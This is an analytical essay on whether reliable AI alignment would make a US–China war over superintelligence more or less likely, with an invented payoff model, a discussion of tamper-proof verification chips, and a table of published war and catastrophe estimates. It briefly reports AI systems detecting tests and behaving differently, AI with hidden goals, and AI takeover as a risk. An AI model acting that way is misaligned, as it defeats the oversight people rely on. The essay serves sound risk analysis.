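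Six sessions are too few to measure how likely an attack would be. Even if nobody had recommended an attack in any of them, the true rate could be as high as 39 percent, by the calculation used for the ten crises. Participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which may make them bolder than real leaders. They may instead be more cautious, because colleagues are watching and they have no angry public to satisfy.

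Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) studied records of 26 older American political-military games and found that senior players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Real leaders might show the same reluctance in a crisis over AI. But those players understood fairly well what nuclear weapons would do. In a game about AGI, the organisers have to decide how powerful the technology is and whether an attack can stop it, and those assumptions may largely determine whether players who accept them attack or wait.

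## Whether solving alignment raises or lowers the risk of war

In the last of the models that RAND published in June 2026, losing control of AI is one of several shared dangers that could lead the United States and China to cooperate. Solving alignment would remove that danger, and perhaps some of the cooperation, but it would also remove one of a rival's reasons to attack. Most authors who write about war over AI assume that nobody can be sure of controlling it, so readers must partly infer what these authors would expect if someone could be sure.

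### How reliable control could prevent a war

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* rests on two fears, one of an accident that kills everyone and the other of domination. Solving alignment would remove only the first. The leading state may also worry that a desperate rival will cut corners and lose control of its own system, which would give the leading state a reason to bomb the rival's data centres. It would no longer have that reason if the rival also had reliable methods of control.

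Rendall and colleagues list several ways in which AGI might promote peace. It could help monitor arms control agreements, and it could make countries so rich that scarcity largely disappears as a cause of conflict. It might also let governments make binding commitments, which a rising state needs to make but otherwise can't. They don't say that these benefits depend on alignment, but most of them probably do; for instance, nobody would want an AI with secret aims to monitor an arms agreement.

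A country could bind itself not to attack first by giving control of its weapons to a system that refuses any order to do so. But Rendall and his co-authors note that binding commitments would create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation. A leading state could set its system to attack unless its rival gave way by a certain date. A declining state could set its own to fight rather than yield, which on Fearon's account might remove its reason to attack now. If both did this over the same dispute, they would be committed to a war that neither could call off.

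### How it could cause one

A superintelligence that might disobey its owner is a poor weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that using advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage may be a "fundamentally flawed strategy", because such systems will probably have goals of their own. The paper doesn't say that solving alignment would remove this objection, but that follows fairly directly. Rivals would also have more reason to believe that a country with superintelligence could dominate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, a comparison that assumes the superintelligence fights for its owner.

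Alignment would also weaken the case for pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The harm from that catastrophe can exceed the value of winning safely, because extinction is worse than losing a contest. If both states think the harm is great enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think it is small, both race. In between, they may both pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

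The preprint varies how bad the catastrophe would be. Alignment would instead make it less likely, but the effect on a government's calculation should be similar. If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, a 15 percent risk of it cancels 60 percent of the value of winning, while a 1 percent risk cancels only 4 percent.

Political support for a halt also depends on whether superintelligence can be made safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, polls found that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. A convincing solution to alignment would meet that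 demand, and many of those people might then drop their opposition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also gives misaligned superintelligence as its main reason for a treaty. It mentions wars caused by weakened deterrence and extreme concentrations of power too. These would remain good reasons for a treaty if alignment were solved, but they are less likely to unite rivals, partly because a government that expects to hold the power may not mind its concentration.

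Agreements would also need better inspections. In the payoff table that Katzke and Futerman use, a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint. If reliable control raised the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 9, just below the 10 for mutual restraint, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If the payoff rose above 10, no inspection could make restraint the better choice.

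All this matters only if fear of an accident is restraining governments. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that it would restrain them much. They think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formal reason. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack avoids retaliation. If a first strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy and its only drawback is possible retaliation, it is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds about 11 percent of the damage from retaliation. Doubling the damage doubles the prize needed. In the paper's AI race, by contrast, waiting gives no protection from a rival's accident, however bad.

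If the fear of losing control of AI does little to restrain governments, solving alignment would remove little restraint. The fear of war would remain, and it restrains governments more effectively because a state that stays out of the AI race gives its rival no reason to attack.

A decisive advantage and reliable control may also be unlikely to occur together. If only a sudden leap would be decisive, as Katzke and Futerman believe, that speed would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. A sudden leap that its owner can control should frighten a rival most, but it may be less likely than the separate chances of a leap and of control would suggest.

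### A small model

The following model is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Two states divide something worth 1. If nobody builds superintelligence, each keeps 0.5. A war destroys 0.4 and leaves each with 0.3. The leading state can also race to build superintelligence. It keeps control of its AI with probability *a*, in which case the rival keeps a share *s* and the leader takes the rest. If the leader loses control, both get nothing.

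Racing is therefore worth *a*(1 − *s*) to the leader and *a* × *s* to the rival. The leader is tempted to race if its payoff from racing is above 0.5, and the rival prefers war to letting the leader finish if its own payoff is below 0.3.

| Chance of control (*a*) | Rival's share (*s*) | Racing is worth to the leader | It leaves the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | The leader holds back |
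| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | The leader is tempted, and the rival prefers war |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.38 | The leader races, and the rival puts up with it |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 | The leader gains nothing, and the rival has no reason to strike |

When the rival's share is 0.2, better control nearly doubles what the rival can expect from a race, from 0.10 to 0.19, but the rival would still rather fight. War becomes more likely because the leader now wants to race. With that share, the leader would race as soon as its chance of keeping control passed 62.5 percent, accepting a risk of ruin of more than one in three. This is consistent with what Hendrycks and his co-authors expect of frightened officials.

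A leader that knew its rival would attack on discovering the project would race only if it thought it had a good enough chance of hiding the work. With *a* at 0.95 and *s* at 0.2, a hidden project is worth 0.76 and a discovered one 0.3, so the chance of hiding it has to be above about 43 percent. If control were only 80 percent likely, that threshold would rise to about 59 percent. Better control makes a leader willing to rely on weaker secrecy, and at the 43 percent threshold it would be accepting a 57 percent chance of war. Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would be almost impossible to hide. A leader that agreed with them would hold back, so the danger in this model comes from a leader that overestimates its ability to keep the project secret.

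The effect of alignment on the risk of war depends on the share the rival can trust it will keep if it loses the race. If that share is 0.5, alignment lowers the risk. A leader with an even chance of controlling its AI would leave the rival an expected 0.25 by racing, which is less than the rival could get by fighting, so the rival would attack. Once control is more than 60 percent likely, the rival no longer has that motive. But if the share is below 0.3, better control can't remove the motive, because even perfect control would leave the rival with less than it could get by fighting.

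The effect of alignment also depends on how destructive a war would be. If war would leave each state with 0.15, a rival that expects a share of 0.2 if the leader controls its AI would fight a leader with a 50 percent chance of control, because waiting would be worth only 0.10. At a 95 percent chance, waiting would be worth 0.19, so the rival would not fight. In that case, alignment would prevent the war, though the rival would hate the terms.

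*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches the related result that when the winner gains less at the loser's expense, states find it rational to pause even if they expect a smaller catastrophe. The assurances Patell and Guest propose are in effect ways to raise *s*, which researchers can't do for states by learning how to control AI. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe two things humanity needs to benefit from AI, each of which depends on the other. One is a way for people to live alongside AI without losing meaningful control of their lives, and the other is a global security system stable enough to let them develop that way of living.

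### When the two sides disagree about control

So far, both states have agreed on how likely the leader is to keep control. In practice, the leader would know much more about its own system. Suppose the rival would keep a share of 0.4 if the leader stayed in control. The leader is 95 percent confident of control, so it values racing at 0.57. On that estimate the rival would get 0.38, and the leader may assume that the rival will reluctantly accept this. But if the rival doesn't believe the leader has solved alignment and puts the chance of control at 50 percent, it expects only 0.20 and attacks. It would wait only if it put that chance above 75 percent.

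Sharing the methods could prevent this war, because the rival's scientists could test them and raise their own estimate. Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on AI safety mainly because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. In the model, however, sharing the methods prevents the war only if the rival can expect a large enough share. If it expects 0.2, it attacks whether or not it believes the leader's methods work.

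Sharing the methods would also help the rival build a controllable system of its own. A trailing state that had held back for fear of an accident might then join the race, and the close contest that followed could be dangerous in other ways. Keeping the methods secret is also risky for the leader, because the rival might go ahead without them and cause a disaster that reached both countries. A leader confident of its own system and frightened by its rival's would then have a reason to attack first. Neither paper on racing discusses this case, but Cold War governments had a comparable interest in the safety of each other's nuclear weapons.

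A government could also wrongly believe it had solved alignment. Rendall and his co-authors fear that apparent success would make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence could never fail. They add that an aligned system might not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. In the model, a leader that believed it had a 95 percent chance of control would race, expecting a payoff of 0.76. If its true chance was 50 percent, racing would be worth 0.40, less than it already had. False confidence would give the leader as much reason to race as a real solution would, without removing the danger of an accident.

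The opposite mistake is also possible. If an American company reassured its customers by boasting of perfect control over its AI, a rival's military might be alarmed and conclude that Washington was about to race, even though American officials privately distrusted the system and had no such plan.

### Could a rival check?

Checking alignment is hard even for the people who build AI. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI system for its behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour stay largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Solving alignment would presumably mean overcoming these problems. But a foreign inspector would still need access to the system to apply the solution, and enough access to examine a model's goals would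 probably be enough to steal the model.

The closest thing to a practical proposal is to build AI chips with an extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The processor could let outsiders verify claims about what the chip had done or would do. Governments might use such chips to confirm that a data centre was following agreed safety rules. Aarne and Petrie also discuss using them for guarantees about the balance of power and countries' sovereignty.

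Rivals would have to trust the chips first. The designer might leave a hidden weakness, as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever their outputs differed. The processors would sit inside several nested enclosures made by different countries.

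An international body would also watch the factories and test a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips. That is useful against a government that needs thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model. A single altered chip would have only a 0.1 percent chance of being caught, and Aarne and Petrie say that one may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. They would also use chip registers, guarded transport and national intelligence agencies.

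Trustworthy chips might prove that developers had trained a model in an agreed way and run the agreed tests on it, but a rival's confidence that the model had the intended goals would still depend on how good those tests were. Even conclusive tests might not reassure the rival. If Chinese inspectors established beyond doubt that an American superintelligence did exactly what Washington wanted, they would also have confirmed that Washington could use it against China.

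China would want to verify that the system would refuse certain American orders. But a system that its owner fully controls doesn't refuse orders unless the owner has given up the power to change it. Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, to protect democracy at home. A system loyal to the American constitution might be harder for a would-be dictator to misuse, but the constitution protects Americans much better than it protects foreigners, and Congress can lawfully declare war.

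Before relying on AI inspectors or automatic commitments, each government would have to be sure that the system served the agreement and not the other side. The most promising uses of aligned AI therefore depend on aligning it to something other than a single state. That may be no harder technically than aligning it to a president, but both governments would have to give up some control over their security, and the leading state has less to gain from doing so.

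### Would AI advisers prevent mistakes?

Some wars start because leaders misjudge each other. Kreps hopes that AGI could help governments foresee how a rival will read their moves, and Rendall and colleagues add that it might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions. But they also warn that AI learns partly from human data and may inherit the prejudices of the people and governments that made it. They add that an enemy may be able to manipulate it with carefully chosen inputs, and that leaders who don't understand these weaknesses may rely on it too much, especially in a crisis that floods them with information and leaves little time to think.

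Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy, argues that AI is poor at tasks that need empathy and a grasp of context. He argues that a system built on the assumption that opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Future systems may be much better at this, but AI abilities develop unevenly, and a government could come to depend on an AI adviser that was excellent at logistics but bad at recognizing an opponent's fear.

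Alignment would help with some of this, because a controllable AI adviser would try to tell its owner the truth if the owner wanted it. But it would also help a leader who had already decided on war to plan it. The adviser would also serve only one side. An American system could give the president an excellent account of American strength, but China would have no more reason to believe that account than it has to believe American claims now, because the United States would still benefit from exaggerating.

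Good advice can't prevent every war. In the model, when *a* is 0.95 and *s* is 0.2, the rival prefers to fight even though neither state has made a mistake. An honest adviser would tell the rival's leaders that they were right to be afraid. It might still suggest ways to raise the share that each side could count on, or show a leader how likely their secret project was to be discovered. Both would help, but by changing the bargain or correcting one particular error.

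### Before and after the system is finished

If nobody can control superintelligence, a rival's last chance to act is before the leading country switches it on, and afterwards neither government may have much influence. If the leading country can control it, both governments will still be making decisions when the system is finished, and they could go to war.

The model treats the rival's share as fixed, but after completion it would depend heavily on whether the rival could still fight. Suppose the rival's nuclear forces survive and a war would still leave it with 0.3. The leader then couldn't force it to accept less. With perfect control, the rival would gain nothing by attacking early, because it could get the same 0.3 later. If control were only 95 percent likely, waiting would be worth 0.285, and the rival's small remaining motive to attack would come entirely from the fear of an accident,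 which alignment would remove.

Suppose that the finished system could disarm the rival, so that a later war would leave it with only 0.05. The rival would know in advance that the leader could force it down to that level. Perfect control would do nothing to prevent an early attack. The danger would be greatest shortly before completion, when the rival could foresee its loss and still resist. Whether alignment brings peace therefore depends partly on the military question on which Fearon and Pimpale disagree.

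The risk of war also depends on when alignment is solved. If researchers published reliable methods of control years before anyone could build superintelligence, governments would have time to bargain over what the loser would keep, but the trailing state would also have years to watch a usable weapon approach. If the leader found the methods at the last moment and kept them secret, the rival might not learn that alignment had been solved until the system was working. An early attack would then be less likely, and much more would depend on what the leader chose to do next.

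A leading state might use a system it controlled to attack and preserve its monopoly, which it could hardly do with a system it didn't control. RAND takes this possibility more seriously than an attack by the trailing state. Patell and Guest think that the belief that a lead will be brief could help rivals to wait. That belief might therefore calm the trailing state before the system is finished, but afterwards it might make the leading state more likely to attack before its monopoly ends.

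## How much risk remains, according to published estimates

Nobody appears to have published a probability that great powers will fight over AI that its owners can control, although researchers have considered the danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes, among its examples, people using an aligned AI to wage an extinction-level war. RAND's researchers judge preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms, but people use "unlikely" for chances as different as one in ten and one in a thousand.

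Oscar Delaney's figures give a 17 percent chance of a Chinese attack without an American retreat. That estimate includes sabotage that might never lead to war, and it doesn't assume the United States could control its AI. Other published estimates cover war for any reason, catastrophe from AI for any reason, or war after AGI whether or not anyone controls the AGI.

### World war after AGI

The closest estimate comes from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability forecasts of future events. In December 2024, 37 forecasters on its question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* put the chance at 10 percent, with a range of 3 to 20 percent. When 36 people had answered, the median was also 10 percent but the mean was 13.5 percent, so a minority must have given much higher probabilities than the rest. By November 2025 the estimate was 8 percent, from 60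 forecasters, according to the page for a companion question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024).

These questions belong to a series about the world five years after AGI. The announcement, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, asks people to assume that humans are not extinct. This assumption is weaker than alignment, because people could survive alongside AI that nobody controlled. The organiser also warned that forecasters have less of a track record on questions this far ahead.

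The question is also a poor measure of the risk of preventive war. A war that permanently stopped every AGI project would not count, because the five-year period would never begin. But the words "will there have been" seem to include a world war that broke out before AGI for unrelated reasons.

Comparing the 8 percent with an ordinary forecast of world war does not reliably show how much risk AGI adds. In September 2026 some 3,300 forecasters gave a 22 percent chance on Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 5 percent for any five-year period, three percentage points below the 8 percent. But different people answered the two questions, almost a year apart, and the Metaculus forecast had been 25 percent in June. The 22 percent also already allows for AGI, since Metaculus lists its early arrival among the factors that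 make world war more likely.

Forecasters in the AGI series think a failure of nuclear deterrence is more likely than a world war. In October 2025, 34 of them gave a 30 percent chance of "yes" to will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). If both this estimate and the 8 percent estimate for world war are right, there is at least a 22 percent chance that deterrence fails without a world war. This could happen if a state that lost its deterrent gave in without fighting. But the forecasters are a small group of volunteers, and different people may have answered each question.

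### War between great powers for any reason

Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, published by 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of some kind of war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. Over the past 500 years, great powers have fought each other about twice a century. At that rate, about 2 percent a year, the chance of another such war within 80 years would be about 80 percent, and the chance of a peace as long as the one since 1945 would be only 20 percent. Clare takes the length of that peace as some evidence that war has become less likely, though the world may just have been lucky. When he adjusted the historical rate to allow for both possibilities, he got a 45 percent chance of a major war by 2100 and 22 percent by 2050.

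He thinks a race for AI could add to the danger, but he doesn't say how much of his one-in-three estimate comes from AI. He also doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment.

The definition of war can change the estimate more than any of this. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in March 2023 gave a 20 percent chance of a third world war before 2050, but their median date for the next great-power war was 2048, which implies about an even chance by then. To count as a world war, a conflict had to kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30 percent of the world's economic output or over half its population. A great-power war only required two of the ten largest military spenders to be at war, and news reports describing them as at war could be enough. An exchange of missiles over data centres might therefore count as a great-power war while falling far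 short of a world war.

Forecasts for particular pairs of countries are closer to the subject. In June 2023, aggregated forecasts gave a 17 percent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, and 19 percent for China and India. Such forecasts can change a lot. An aggregated forecast in June 2023 gave a 20 percent chance of war between the United States and Russia before 2050, but in October 2025 the forecast on another Metaculus question, AlyssaStevens' *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021), was 10 percent.

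Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked directly about nuclear war. The median expert estimated a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 1 percent among superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 10 percent among a sample of the American public. Respondents thought such a war was most likely to be between Russia and NATO, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries. If the experts' 5 percent were divided equally among the five, a war between the United States and China would account for about one percentage point.

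Opinion polls are much more alarming. In an Atlantic Council survey from early 2025, quoted in Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?*, 40 percent of respondents expected a world war within ten years. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) reports that 40 to 46 percent of people in Germany, France, Britain and the United States think one is likely within five years.

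Those figures are shares of people, though, and are a poor guide to the probability of war. If 40 percent of respondents expect a world war, the average estimate of its probability could be 25 percent or 63 percent. It is 25 percent if those respondents put the chance at 55 percent and everyone else puts it at 5 percent, and 63 percent if they put it at 90 percent and everyone else puts it at 45 percent.

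### Catastrophe without an AI takeover

Some estimates separate harm by AI that escapes control from harm by people. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out the parts:

- 22 percent for an AI takeover
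- 9 percent for most people dying in other ways, such as more destructive war or terrorism
- 15 percent for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia

Christiano described these numbers as best guesses that changed from day to day, and told readers not to defer to them. The 9 percent is also a poor measure of the danger of war. It includes terrorism, but leaves out a nuclear war that killed a billion people, because most of humanity would survive.

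*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay disputing the view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, estimates a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everybody. It puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 percent. That second estimate could include a lasting dictatorship that arises without war.

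For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The researchers then estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, including a war that AI had made worse, and of "other scenarios." Among the 75 who replied, the median for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. Individual answers varied widely, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

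The more recent *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 59 people at a meeting on existential risk in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The survey gives no figure for war. One respondent thought full extinction hard to bring about and was mostly thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Nearly three quarters of respondents wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, so many of them worry about AI that obeys its owners. Readers objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who already thought alike.

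Journalists often call such numbers *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

| What the estimate covers | Figure | By when | Who gave it | Assumes AGI? | Assumes alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World war around AGI | 8% | Five years after AGI | 60 Metaculus forecasters, November 2025 (will_aldred) | Yes | No |
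| World war with over 10 million deaths | 22% | 2050 | About 3,300 forecasters on Metaculus, September 2026 | No | No |
| Any great-power war | About 33% | 2050 | Clare, for 80,000 Hours, 2023 | No | No |
| US–China war | 17% | 2035 | Aggregated forecast in 80,000 Hours, June 2023 | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) | 2045 | Open Nuclear Network, 2024 | No | No |
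| Most people die, but not in an AI takeover | 9% | Within about ten years of powerful AI | Christiano, 2023 | Yes, or something close | No |
| AI-related war, if AI leads to an existential catastrophe | 10–12.5% | No date | 75 researchers, 2021 | Assumes a catastrophe involving AI | No |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% | 2100 | 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, 2026 | No | No |

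### Why the figures cannot be added or subtracted

A nuclear war between the United States and China over AI could belong in almost every row of the table, so adding the rows would count it several times. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* attributes nearly half the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 to AI, and most of the rest to nuclear war and biological disasters. It isn't obvious whether a nuclear war over AI should count under AI or under nuclear war.

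The overlap can be wide. A reader asked Clarke and his co-authors about a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. They replied that they had meant to count such a war as a catastrophe due to AI, but weren't sure respondents had understood this. Even the medians within their survey add up to somewhere between 70 and 82.5 percent, rather than 100.

Christiano's estimates imply a remaining risk of about 31 percent if solving alignment makes AI takeover impossible. Subtracting the 22 percent for takeover from his total of 46 gives only 24 percent, which is too low because the other outcomes, which had a combined probability of 78 percent, must now add up to 100. The same rescaling raises the 9 percent for war, terrorism and similar causes to nearly 12. Both rescaled figures assume governments would behave the same whether or not they could control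 their AI, and they probably wouldn't.

The estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. A forecaster can convert a 25-year risk into a five-year risk by assuming that every year is equally dangerous, as in the comparison with the Metaculus question on world war. But a war over AI would be most likely in the few years when one state seemed about to finish a decisive system, so averaging over decades would greatly understate the risk in those years.

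### An estimate in four steps

Since nobody has published the number, the most useful thing is to see what someone would have to believe to arrive at a given answer. Suppose that AI is controllable and that one great power is getting close to superintelligence. A nuclear war then requires four things to happen in turn. Leaders come to believe that the system would be decisive, the two sides fail to reach a settlement, one of them attacks, and the attack grows into a nuclear war. The probability is the product of the four:

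**P(nuclear war) = P(belief) × P(no settlement) × P(attack) × P(nuclear escalation)**

Each figure must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The third, for example, is the chance that a government will attack if it believes the system would be decisive and has not reached a settlement. The inputs in the next table are invented.

| Step | Lower figure | Higher figure | Lower total if only this step is raised |
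|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe in a decisive advantage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| No settlement | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| One side attacks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.35% |
| The attack becomes nuclear war | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| **All four together** | **about 0.5%** | **about 8%** | |

Neither set of inputs looks absurd, yet the second total is 18 times the first. The chance of attack contributes most to this difference, because its higher figure is three times its lower one, while no other input more than doubles. That wide range reflects how unsure people are about whether a state would attack. Because the inputs are multiplied, raising any one of them by 10 percent raises the total by 10 percent. Adding a fixed amount has the largest effect on the smallest input, so adding 0.1 to the chance of attack doubles the lower total, while adding 0.1 to the chance of belief raises it by only a fifth.

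The probabilities of the steps also tend to rise together. Leaders who are sure that a rival's system would be decisive may be harder to satisfy with a settlement and more willing to attack. If the lower and higher sets of inputs are equally likely to be right, averaging their totals gives 4.3 percent. Multiplying the midpoints of the inputs gives only 2.5 percent, because that method treats the four uncertainties as independent.

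There is little published evidence for the inputs. Delaney's estimates cover only one country's beliefs and its readiness to use sabotage, which is much easier to order than a missile strike. Metaculus gives a 30 percent chance that AGI will end nuclear deterrence, but leaders' beliefs about this could differ from the forecast. Solving alignment would also raise some of the inputs and lower others, because it would strengthen belief in a decisive advantage but remove the fear of accidents.

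Better inputs to these estimates are possible. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), researchers imagined worst cases, identified the trends that would have to combine to cause them, and worked with Metaculus to write questions about those trends for experienced forecasters. Nobody seems to have done the same for a contest over controllable AI. Forecasters could reasonably estimate, for example, the chance that within two years a government will publicly describe a rival's AI as a threat to its survival, and they could later be scored on their answers.

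The calculation leaves out wars that don't begin with a belief that AI is decisive, such as a flash war or a war over Taiwan. It also covers only one contest. With five similar contests in a row, each at the lower risk, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 2.2 percent. Estimating the overall probability of such a war would also require multiplying by the chance that great powers ever face each other with controllable AI of this kind.

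### From nuclear war to permanent collapse

Civilisation could recover even from a nuclear war that was the worst event in history. In Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021), the median answer from 26 forecasters is a fall of 4.65 percent, or about 380 million people at today's population. A quarter of the answers are below 1.25 percent and a quarter are above 38.5 percent, which would mean more than 3 billion deaths. In the series on life after AGI, the 142 forecasters who had answered will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) by October 2025 put the chance of extinction from any cause at 2 percent.

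Whether a nuclear war would permanently end civilisation depends mainly on factors unrelated to AI or the war's cause. Smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests, and the survivors might be less able to withstand a second disaster such as a pandemic. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 0.074 percent chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists gave 0.55 percent. The two groups' estimates were closer for nuclear catastrophe than for extinction, so they may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the likelihood of war.

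The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 at one in a thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the risk from nuclear weapons over the next century at about one in ten thousand. Both figures combine the chance of a war with the chance that it has permanent effects. In 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11 percent chance of a global thermonuclear war by 2070. Dividing Ord's figure by that chance implies that a little under 1 percent of such wars would be existential catastrophes, and dividing the 80,000 Hours figure implies a little under 0.1 percent. These results are very rough because the time periods don't match.

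At 1 percent, the four-step totals of about 0.5 and 8 percent fall to roughly 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 1,200. At 0.1 percent, they are ten times smaller still.

Ord also argues that great-power war raises other existential risks, which his figure for nuclear war alone does not include. Clare argues that rivalry can raise such risks even if it never becomes war. For example, Soviet leaders kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Clare puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 percent, counting non-nuclear weapons as well as nuclear ones.

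The upper part of that range comes partly from a model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who studied the size of wars since 1816. The typical war in the data killed about 8,000 soldiers, but the average is 334,000 because a few wars were far larger than the rest. Extending that pattern, the model gives any new war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, or 1.5 percent over a century with 50 wars. Clare thinks this is too high, because such a war would have to be more than 100 times the size of the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. The data also come from wars fought with cannons, tanks and aircraft, so they can't show how far a war would spread if one side had biological weapons or drone swarms designed by a superintelligence.
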